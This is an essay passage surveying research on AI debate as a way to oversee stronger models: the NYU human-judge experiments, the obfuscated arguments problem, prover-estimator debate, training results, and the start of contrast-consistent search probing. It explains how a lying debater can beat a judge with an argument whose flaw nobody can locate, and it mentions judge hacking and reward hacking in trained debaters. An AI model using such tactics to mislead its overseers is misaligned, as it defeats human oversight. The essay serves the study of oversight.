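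The argument assumes that the players never overlook a lie and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy and said that experiments would have to show whether debate works with real people and AI systems. In the one small experiment they reported, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to stick to one digit.

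They also suggested how to run further tests, which in effect settled in advance part of what would count as fair. Most AI systems were then weaker than people, so the three proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that they would know more than the judge instead of thinking better. They proposed using human debaters until language models improved. Debaters in the real game may both defend the same answer, but for experiments they recommended assigning one side to lie, because people may tend to be honest. The NYU researchers later did all three, and debate's originators could hardly have objected.

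### Stories as a test of expertise

The NYU tests are a form of sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters use questions whose answers they know. Julian Michael, one of the NYU researchers, explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that sandwiching tests whether a method can raise non-experts to the level of experts.

The NYU group took its questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. Anyone who has read the story counts as an expert. This makes it easy to create a knowledge gap between debaters and judge, and the judge can't fill it from general knowledge because the stories are fictional. But the debaters' only advantage is knowledge, whereas the AI systems that debate is meant for might also reason better than their judges.

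### One argument each

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers, one right and one wrong, in up to 500 characters and added one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

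The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. All of them could search the story. Some also saw the quotations for each side, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The table shows how often they were right. It gives ranges because the researchers picked the wrong answers in three ways, some of which made the questions harder than others.

| What the judges saw | Correct answers |
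|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped a little, but adding arguments did not help further. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and had stopped reading them.

The researchers checked whether the judges were careless or rushed, as a supporter of debate might suspect. They included trick questions, some of which paired the wrong answer with an irrelevant argument, and the median judge got 88.9 per cent of them right. In pilot studies, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made very little difference. Still, noticing an irrelevant argument is much easier than deciding which of two plausible ones is misleading.

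Parrish and colleagues said that their study was not strong evidence against debate. They suggested that debate might need several turns, whereas the writers in their study had argued independently of one another. They were right to be cautious, because debate's central claim is that a lie is easier to refute than to sustain, and these writers had no chance to refute each other.

### Christiano's prediction

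Sam Bowman, who led the NYU group, announced the result on an alignment forum on 12 April 2022, in a post titled *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022). He called it "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. He said it probably should not change anyone's view of debate unless they were interested in this exact application.

Two people who had run debate experiments together at OpenAI replied. Beth Barnes wrote that she had tried debates about a short story herself and did not expect them to work robustly. Readers often can't say why they think a passage implies something, and a debater can't defend a reason they can't put into words. The evidence may also be spread over ten quotations that each prove little, a problem Ought's judges had with the film reviews. But she guessed that the NYU test had instead failed because the debates did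 not go deep enough.

Christiano was more hopeful. He praised the group for publishing a negative result and thought the questions would be good for testing more sophisticated forms of debate. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle them, and wrote that if they couldn't, "it would be a pretty significant update about debate / the nature of human reasoning". He added that the debates might have to get pretty complicated, and that another method might be easier.

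Christiano also said that the problem was close enough to what he cared about. This commits him more than his earlier remarks about Ought did, because he accepted the questions as a fair task before anyone had the results of longer debates. If those debates had failed, he could not easily have objected that stories were the wrong subject, whereas Barnes could have, because she had given her reasons beforehand. But he did not say how many turns a debate would need or how accurate the judges would have to be.

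### Adding a rebuttal

The next test came in October. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, took arguments from the first study and had professional writers rebut each one. They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, could look at the story, and could decline to answer.

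When there was little reward for declining to answer, judges who saw only the story and quotations were right on 74.8 per cent of the questions. Those who also read the arguments were right on 72.8 per cent, and on 72.2 per cent after reading the rebuttals. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to decline unless they were at least 75 per cent sure. Under the new payments, the figures after the second judgement were 66.7 per cent without the arguments and 64.7 per cent with them. None of the differences between judges who read the arguments and those who did not was statistically significant.

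Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers checked a sample and found that 90 per cent of the rebuttals for right answers, and 85 per cent of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the opposing argument. They also rated the arguments highly. But some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation. The judges also had limited room to improve. Those who saw no arguments already got about 81 per cent of the questions they chose to answer right, and even people with unlimited reading time get only about 90 per cent of QuALITY's hard questions right.

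This time Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, though they said it might help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. Bowman added the result to the discussion under his April post. He wrote that the group was still "broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", and not with such limits on time and discussion. He said they would now search more quickly through other settings.

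Whether this was the failure Christiano described depends on what he meant by "multi-turn". The debates had two turns, and the researchers used the heading "Multi-Turn Writing Task" for the rebuttals. But no writer had to answer a rebuttal, so misleading rebuttals went unchallenged. In the holiday example, the debate would have ended before anyone mentioned the express passport service.

The result is better read as modest evidence against debate than as the significant failure Christiano had in mind. A defender who objected that two turns were too few would not be inventing an excuse, because Christiano had said in April that the debates might have to get complicated. But he had not said how complicated, so a defender could have made the same objection after five or ten turns. Christiano did not reply to the update in that discussion. The next year, the NYU group thanked him, Irving and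 Barnes for comments on a draft of its third study. He was therefore still advising, though the acknowledgement does not show what he thought of the second study.

### Full debates

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same collection of stories but changed almost everything else. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers. The judge never saw the story. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns writing up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

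A judge who gave the right answer a probability p and asked for t extra rounds scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer a 50 per cent chance would score −1, while one who asked for two extra rounds and gave the right answer a 90 per cent chance would score about −0.25. The scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting honestly how sure they were and for ending the debate before they had seen most of the story.

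For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They designed this as a worst case of training by human approval, where a system might learn to give answers that only sound right. They also repeated both debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
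|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that flaws in the questions limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5 per cent accuracy. Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored better than someone who guessed at the start and stopped.

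With GPT-4, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and often repeated itself. As an adviser, it was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). When human advisers had to lie, they deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate will matter more as AI systems get better at arguing. They acknowledged that they might not have prompted GPT-4 well enough, and that dishonest debaters might have winning strategies that their human debaters hadn't discovered.

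The researchers gave three reasons why debate might have succeeded here after failing twice. Debaters had to expect another round in which an opponent could expose them. Judges could ask about anything they had not understood. Because the judges could not skim the story, they had to pay attention to the arguments. The debaters and judges had also changed, and the new ones had more practice at arguing. Because all of this changed at once, it is impossible to tell which changes mattered.

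The researchers had also changed the comparison. In 2022 they compared judges who read arguments and quotations with judges who read only the quotations. In 2023 they compared judges who heard two opposed debaters with judges who consulted one unreliable adviser, and nobody saw the quotations alone. Judges nearly always began close to 50 per cent, so something in the debates clearly helped them, but some of the gain may have come from the quotations, as it did in the first study. The third study is therefore good evidence that an opponent makes an unreliable expert safer to consult. It does not overturn the earlier finding that arguments added nothing to quotations for a reader who could skim the text.

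The study also had practical weaknesses. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over the summer. The two most accurate judges, both authors of the paper, got all 36 of their human debates right, which implies that the other judges were right about 80 per cent of the time. Those two did less well in the other settings, so they may account for part of the gap between debate and consultancy.

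### The argument over "promising"

On 17 November 2023 a user posted the paper's abstract for discussion (habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*). One commenter objected to its description of debate as a promising approach. The commenter thought academics have to present every result as positive, so they would have called debate promising whatever they found. The commenter therefore thought readers should treat this result as negative. After looking at the data, the commenter added that only one pair of conditions differed significantly, and that the difference was barely significant.

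Someone else and Michael both pointed out that members of the same group had already reported, in the titles of two papers, that debate did not help. Michael wrote that he saw the new result as positive and would have said otherwise in the paper if he hadn't. The group had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy, and had treated this as its main comparison from the start. He wished they had more data, but each debate took about two hours of people's time. He also said he was an optimist about debate.

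The accusation fails as it stands. Bowman was an author of all three papers, and Vishakh Padmakumar of the second and third, so the group did publish negative results about debate. Michael was not an author of either earlier paper, but nothing suggests that he would have hidden a failure.

A weaker version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. The group reported each result honestly, yet its opinion of debate as a whole hardly changed. It treated one failure as a very slight update, stayed broadly optimistic after a second, and considered a narrow success promising. Each of these judgements is defensible on its own. But after the second failure Bowman announced a search through other settings, and a group that tries enough settings will probably find one in which debate seems to help, even if it never does. Publishing the failures reduces this danger because readers can count them. The group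 could have reduced it further by saying in advance how many failures would make it less optimistic.

The commenter was not optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect than the study found. Even so, the commenter also reported learning little from the result, because they generally suspected that experiments tend not to measure what their designers think they measure. That suspicion would apply equally to a study that found a large effect.

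habryka, meanwhile, had posted the abstract because of a puzzle about the set-up. A lying adviser who refused to say anything should leave the judge guessing and so succeed half the time, yet the human liars had succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. Michael explained that the judge knew which answer the adviser had to defend, so an adviser who stayed silent would give the game away. In this case the people who designed the test had knowledge that a careful reader lacked, and one sentence was enough to pass it on. habryka could then check that the explanation made sense, and agreed that it did.

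### Language models as debaters

Two larger studies followed in 2024, and Quanta Magazine described them as the first empirical evidence that debate between two language models helps a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the QuALITY stories to strong models but not to the judges. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate, against 60 per cent for a naive baseline, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, against 48. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In an online discussion of that paper, a reader thanked Kenton and colleagues for openly correcting some of the results.

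A critic of the Khan study objected that the debaters know more about the stories than the judge but are no cleverer, while future AI systems may be both better informed and cleverer. The objection also applies to the NYU tests. One of the study's authors replied that hiding information was a good method for the time being, but that once GPT-5 existed, researchers should instead have two copies of it debate with GPT-4 as the judge, and all three should see the same material. If this did not make GPT-4 more accurate on tasks where GPT-5 is much better, the author would think less of debate.

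This is the clearest condition for failure that anyone in this dispute has stated, since it specifies the debaters, the judge and the comparison. It came from someone who had tested debate, not one of its originators. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, so the debaters the author had in mind now exist.

The same author reported a partial check on the NYU result. The Khan team had used GPT-4 to judge the transcripts from Michael and colleagues, and it was also more accurate on debates than on consultancies. This suggests that the difference does not depend on a few talented human judges. But the stories are freely available online, as Michael and colleagues had warned, and some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

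None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, which is the main part of the original proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment that did, and in which judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The researchers also trained models for single-turn debates, in which neither side replies to the other. Judges were as accurate on these as on two-turn debates, and again did better with stronger debaters.

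This result casts doubt on the explanation that nearly everyone gave in 2022. Parrish and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano all suspected that the first test failed because the debates were too short. If trained models can help a judge in a single turn, the missing rebuttals may have mattered less than the writers' lack of training or the judges' freedom to skim the story. The self-play researchers also trained models to persuade a judge without an opponent, then showed the judge one such model on each side. This looked the same to the judge as a one-turn debate, but the models trained against an opponent led to more accurate judgements. Training against an opponent seems to have made their arguments more useful. The freelance writers in the first test worked for a bonus and had no such training, so the test matched the proposal less closely than its critics or defenders noticed when it appeared.

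Research on debate continues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has another positive result in its title and still cites the single-turn paper. Irving, meanwhile, has worked on what the experiments would have to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which he wrote with Buhl, Pfau and others, outlines the argument a developer would need to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. It lists the argument's assumptions and the research still needed to make debate work, so that other people can test those assumptions without asking Irving which ones matter.

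## The obfuscated arguments problem, found by debate's own researchers

The NYU researchers measured whether debate made judges more accurate. Before any of their studies, a team at OpenAI had used human debates to look for ways a liar could win. The team included Christiano and Irving, two of debate's three originators. It found several tricks and changed the rules to stop them, but in 2020 it published one it did not know how to stop.

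### Changing the rules after each failure

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. Barnes was not one of the method's originators. Filan (2021) later interviewed her about what she had learned from the human debates.

The team first planned experiments similar to those NYU later ran. Crowdworkers would judge transcripts of free-form debates, and the team would compare their accuracy with that of people who had read a single explanation or nothing. The researchers dropped this plan, partly because crowdworkers rushed. But debate was still unreliable when they brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The researchers then replaced the baseline comparison with a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, taking at most ten minutes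 to read the debate and decide.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could not see, as NYU later did. They preferred physics because the judge had to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. In later trials they accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

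Whenever the honest debater lost, the researchers tried to describe the dishonest debater's trick exactly, changed the rules to block it, and ran more debates. If a version of the rules worked, they planned to test it on harder questions and offer a reward to anyone who could break it. The table shows some of the rule changes.

| How the liar won | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
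| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used vague words and chose their meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater, made when the debater wrote the words |
| Kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended | Debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next topic |
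| Claimed to be 99.99 per cent sure when 98 per cent was right, and usually won | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

A person can't be copied the way an AI system can, so in the human debates a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead.

After every failure, the team wrote down new rules and tested those too, although the rewriting may look like the shifting definition that Ruth's critics would fear. The team had also said what would count as a negative result: a clearly stated problem that made debate impossible for some kinds of question, or a dishonest strategy that reliably won.

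### One false step among a thousand

By the end of 2019 the researchers had noticed that a liar could win with an argument too big for either debater to understand. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and gave a recipe for making such an argument for any false claim.

Alice, who has to defend F, chooses a statement A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

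1. A
2. A ⇒ F (if A is true, so is F)

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. Bob knows that F is false, but he doesn't know whether A is true, so he can't tell which assertion to attack. Alice can now defend each assertion in the same way. To support A, she chooses another uncertain statement, B, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. After she does the same for the other assertion, her argument has four steps, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds it has 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. Bob knows that the argument fails, but he has to admit that any given step is almost certainly right.

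A judge who checks 50 of the 1,024 steps at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one. Now suppose that Alice is honest and gives a correct proof of the same length, in which every step is necessary. Bob falsely claims that it contains a mistake, but he can't say where. The judge checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong, which is also what happens 95 per cent of the time when Alice is lying. The judge therefore can't trust arguments like this without often believing liars, or reject them without also rejecting honest proofs.

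Because Alice doesn't need to know where her own mistake is, lying is now easier than refuting the lie, which reverses debate's central claim. The original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano found that people could exploit the problem in ordinary language, and said that Irving and others had raised its general form years earlier.

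The researchers could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The liar picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the false answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The liar then argues for that subclaim and repeats the process. The honest arguments were too complex to stand out. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

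The two researchers concluded that they had been too optimistic. They thought debate could establish a conclusion if the argument was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it, but that many important decisions depended on arguments of neither kind. They also expected the problem to affect amplification, where a question may be split into subquestions that the model cannot answer. A reader who asked for details was told that a post would follow soon, but another reader later looked for it and couldn't find it.

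This evidence is a weak measure of how often debate fails. The researchers gave no success rate and used a small set of questions, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The evidence is much stronger as a counterexample, because anyone can check the logic with pencil and paper.

Outsiders would have had trouble producing this result. If freelance writers had confused a judge with long arguments, a defender of debate could have blamed unskilled debaters, careless judges or outdated rules. The OpenAI team had dealt with each of these first. Its debaters understood the physics and had practised deceiving people, and the team looked for the most damaging strategy a dishonest debater could use. To be cautious, it had let the dishonest debater choose which disputed point to debate next. The NYU researchers recorded how often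 judges were right on average, which is little evidence about a strategy that none of the debaters has thought of. Christiano also had nothing obvious to gain from announcing a flaw in his own method, so readers had less reason to doubt the result.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two researchers at Google DeepMind proposed new rules intended to deal with the problem (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*). Bob now only has to say how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false step as the old rules required. In this version, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

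1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her answer is right.
2. Alice breaks her claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4. Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
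6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, which shows how far out Bob's final estimate was.

Each round is worth more points than the last. If Bob lies at first, he must eventually either start telling the truth or face the human judge, and an honest Alice then wins more points than she has lost so far.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

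0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she says his estimate is too high, she also gets nothing on average. An error that Alice can't find no longer helps her.

Honest arguments are harder to protect. Suppose all ten steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can still give each step a 90 per cent chance of being true and insist that one is false, which would make the conclusion false too. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each step is off by only 0.1. If each step rests on ten more, he can spread the error across those and be off by only 0.01 on each.

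The proposal therefore depends on an assumption about how errors spread, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. For a chain of ten necessary steps, ρ is 10. But suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies are favourable, and two-thirds are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

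The difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks roughly as 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. In the 1,024-step proof, ρ is 2 at each of ten levels, so the difference is about 1/1,024, and the new rules are no better than checking steps at random.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorists judge such rules by their soundness and completeness. Rules are sound if a competent opponent can stop a false claim from winning, and complete if someone defending a true claim can win. Debate needs both, because rules that made the judge reject every claim would be sound but useless.

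For soundness, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras aimed to show that Bob, with somewhat more computing power than Alice, can answer any strategy she chooses and keep her from gaining, on average, when she gives wrong answers. This doesn't require her arguments to be stable. Completeness requires that Alice can find a stable way to break down her claim and that she knows the right answer to every subclaim. The rules reject a true claim that has no stable argument.

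The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It establishes that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it. The proof builds this strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on the strategy's size also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can use only a few in each round.

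The people judging the last round must not be consistently biased in one direction either. When a reader raised this, Irving called it a big issue, particularly if AI systems did safety research under this kind of supervision, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### Who may say that the problem is solved

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, posted on an alignment forum on 17 June. Barnes wrote the most popular comment. The mathematics impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading", and believed the authors were going to change it.

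Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but that this would still be news to most people. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, and that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She said anyone could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty was doing that without also ignoring honest arguments.

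Irving had invented debate, Barnes had written the objection, and Christiano, who had done both, took no part in the discussion. If only originators could rule on such questions, it would be unclear which of them to ask. Barnes has some authority over what she meant, and Irving over what his protocol is for, but a reader can settle most of this without relying on either. The 2020 post describes the problem as being unable to distinguish certain dishonest arguments from honest ones. The new protocol doesn't distinguish them, and rejects both when they are unstable. Barnes was therefore right that the original problem remained, but the protocol is still an advance because a liar no longer benefits from the problem.

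Irving replied to her comment with "I agree with this!", and the announcement had already said that nobody knew whether most questions have stable arguments. They still disagreed about how much the advance mattered and what to call it.

Barnes questioned her own evidence. She thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The honest debaters in her trials might also have used the wrong tactics, and perhaps could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Barnes had found the flaw, yet she raised the kind of excuse a defender of debate might have offered. She still thought there were clear counterexamples. One, which she credited to Christiano, was a model that learns to translate without examples of correct translations. It may know what a sentence means but have no compact argument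 for it.

The discussion also brought out an assumption that the originators had not stated clearly. A reader, Gurkenglas, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same abilities, and that a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. He thought the originators might have failed to say so explicitly because they had been "intentionally living in" that setting for years. The mathematics contained the assumption, but Irving was surprised that the word "heuristic" had dropped out of the final text. Insiders may know a proposal so well that they no longer notice what readers need to be told.

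### What other people found in the mathematics

No one in that discussion mentioned that the main theorem was wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) published a corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* in July. The first version had defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors, found and fixed the error, and their names are now on the paper. The corrected version keeps the title that Barnes objected to, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

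In the corrected paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say they believe a guarantee about averages is the best anyone can hope for. Three months later, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) gave a guarantee for each individual question, covering the same stable problems. Brown-Cohen was also an author of this second paper, but Irving was not.

In the newer protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ, a measure of how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate moves to that subclaim. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level. Suppose that she cites 99 papers for a claim, two-thirds of them favourable, and that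 each paper rests on 99 others in the same way, for three levels. Checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. In a single debate, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, and so at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. A few hundred debates would almost certainly expose it.

Li and colleagues also proved that, for any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ. For the 1,024-step proof, a protocol that is right 90 per cent of the time must ask about at least 820 of the steps. This supports Barnes on completeness, since no protocol of this kind can reliably confirm a long honest argument that needs every step without asking about most of them.

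It doesn't rule out everything she hoped for. She had suggested that a protocol might recognise cases in which the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. A mathematician, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is sound, even within a long proof. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's own knowledge in a similar way.

### Experiments too weak to find the flaw

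In his reply to Barnes, Irving added that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An underpowered experiment would probably miss an effect even if it existed. Irving was saying that the experiments had missed a fault in his own method, whereas people often make this complaint to excuse a method that has shown no benefit. If he is right, favourable studies of debate are less reassuring than they look, since judges may have done well only because no debater tried the most dangerous strategy.

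A small study could miss the effect of obfuscation. Suppose obfuscation lowered judges' accuracy from 84 per cent, the figure in the third NYU study, to 80 per cent. Under the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 1,400 debates with obfuscation and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The NYU group held 154 human debates. More debates would not help, though, if the debaters never obfuscate or if the questions make obfuscation difficult. When the questions are about a short story, for example, someone who has read it can probably quote a passage against most false claims.

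Irving named no particular study and didn't explain what he meant by "in various ways", so other people can't easily check the remark. He also had some stake in the verdict, since finding past experiments inadequate is a reason to fund new ones, and he mentioned in the same discussion that his institute was offering grants. But others can act on his conclusion that more experiments with people were needed, along with sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

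Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard, such as getting the right answer very reliably. She argued that researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a significant margin need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently told Pfau that this difference set Barnes's experiments apart. Pfau suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The experimenters would know the answer, but the debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, which gives a dishonest debater plenty of room to mislead the judge.

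### Tests with trained models

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and others at the UK AI Security Institute gives such experiments a practical purpose. In the sketch, developers would fine-tune a language model through debates that meet the theory's requirements, then support their safety case with theory and experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who include one of the sketch's authors, write that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". One hole is whether honest answers in the relevant field usually have stable arguments, which a developer would need to know.

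Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe an attempt by outsiders to train models with the prover-estimator protocol. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on questions from the same story collection as the NYU studies, with larger models as the final judge. Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. They attribute this failure to a basic mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach, not just to the models' size.

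Guan and Hou followed Brown-Cohen and Irving's important recommendation to update the estimator more often than the prover, and updated it five times as often. In the theory the estimator gains whatever the prover loses, but Guan and Hou trained it only to give accurate probabilities. To reflect the stability requirement, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. That makes the last judgement more reliable, but it doesn't address stability, which concerns how a conclusion depends on its subclaims. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability.

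The failure is therefore weak evidence against the protocol. It does not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee that training will find the right strategies, but it does count against the theoretical paper's more practical claim that standard training methods should be enough. Anyone can see these differences by comparing the two papers, without asking Irving. Repeating the test with a stronger model, Bob's proper reward and arguments known to be stable would show whether the differences matter.

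Training can also go wrong when debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A research update posted in July 2026 reported in its title that training on debate games had made proposals more accurate "alongside Judge Hacking". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training in which an AI system supplies the feedback. Its title is more favourable, but the paper still lists making judges harder to exploit as future work, along with extending debate to "fuzzy" tasks whose answers no program can check. Obfuscation would be hardest to detect on those tasks, because experimenters would often not know that the liar had won.

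## Contrast-consistent search, tested by outsiders

The arguments over factored cognition and debate dragged on partly because nobody had specified how deep a tree or how long a debate had to be. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which four researchers published in December 2022, looks for what a language model treats as true by examining its internal activity instead of its answers. Its central claim can be written in one line of algebra, so the several outsiders who tested it over the following year could work out what it claimed without asking its originators.

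Burns, Ye and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained on human approval may still represent the truth internally, even if it has learned to give answers that only sound right, because representing the truth helps with many tasks.

### How the method works

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that converts activations into a probability. Researchers usually train probes on statements they have labelled true or false, but they can't label a statement if nobody knows whether it is true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels.

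1. The researchers take a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. They run both texts through the model and record the activations. From each they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. They train a probe to give the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻, while making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

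L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if it gave both texts 0.5, and 1.45 if it gave both 0.9. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85, or "Yes".

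If the probe gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, the loss would also be 0.05, but the answer would be that cats are not mammals. The loss doesn't distinguish truth from its exact opposite. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one, a choice that uses the labels. They also described a way to choose that, in principle, doesn't need labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argues that contrast-consistent search (CCS) should find truth because truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Outsiders could test this claim directly.

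### The original results

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of the questions, so they left it out of the averages.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that it gives each answer equally often | 67.2% |
| Splitting the pairs along the direction in which their activations differ most | 70.1% |
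| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% |

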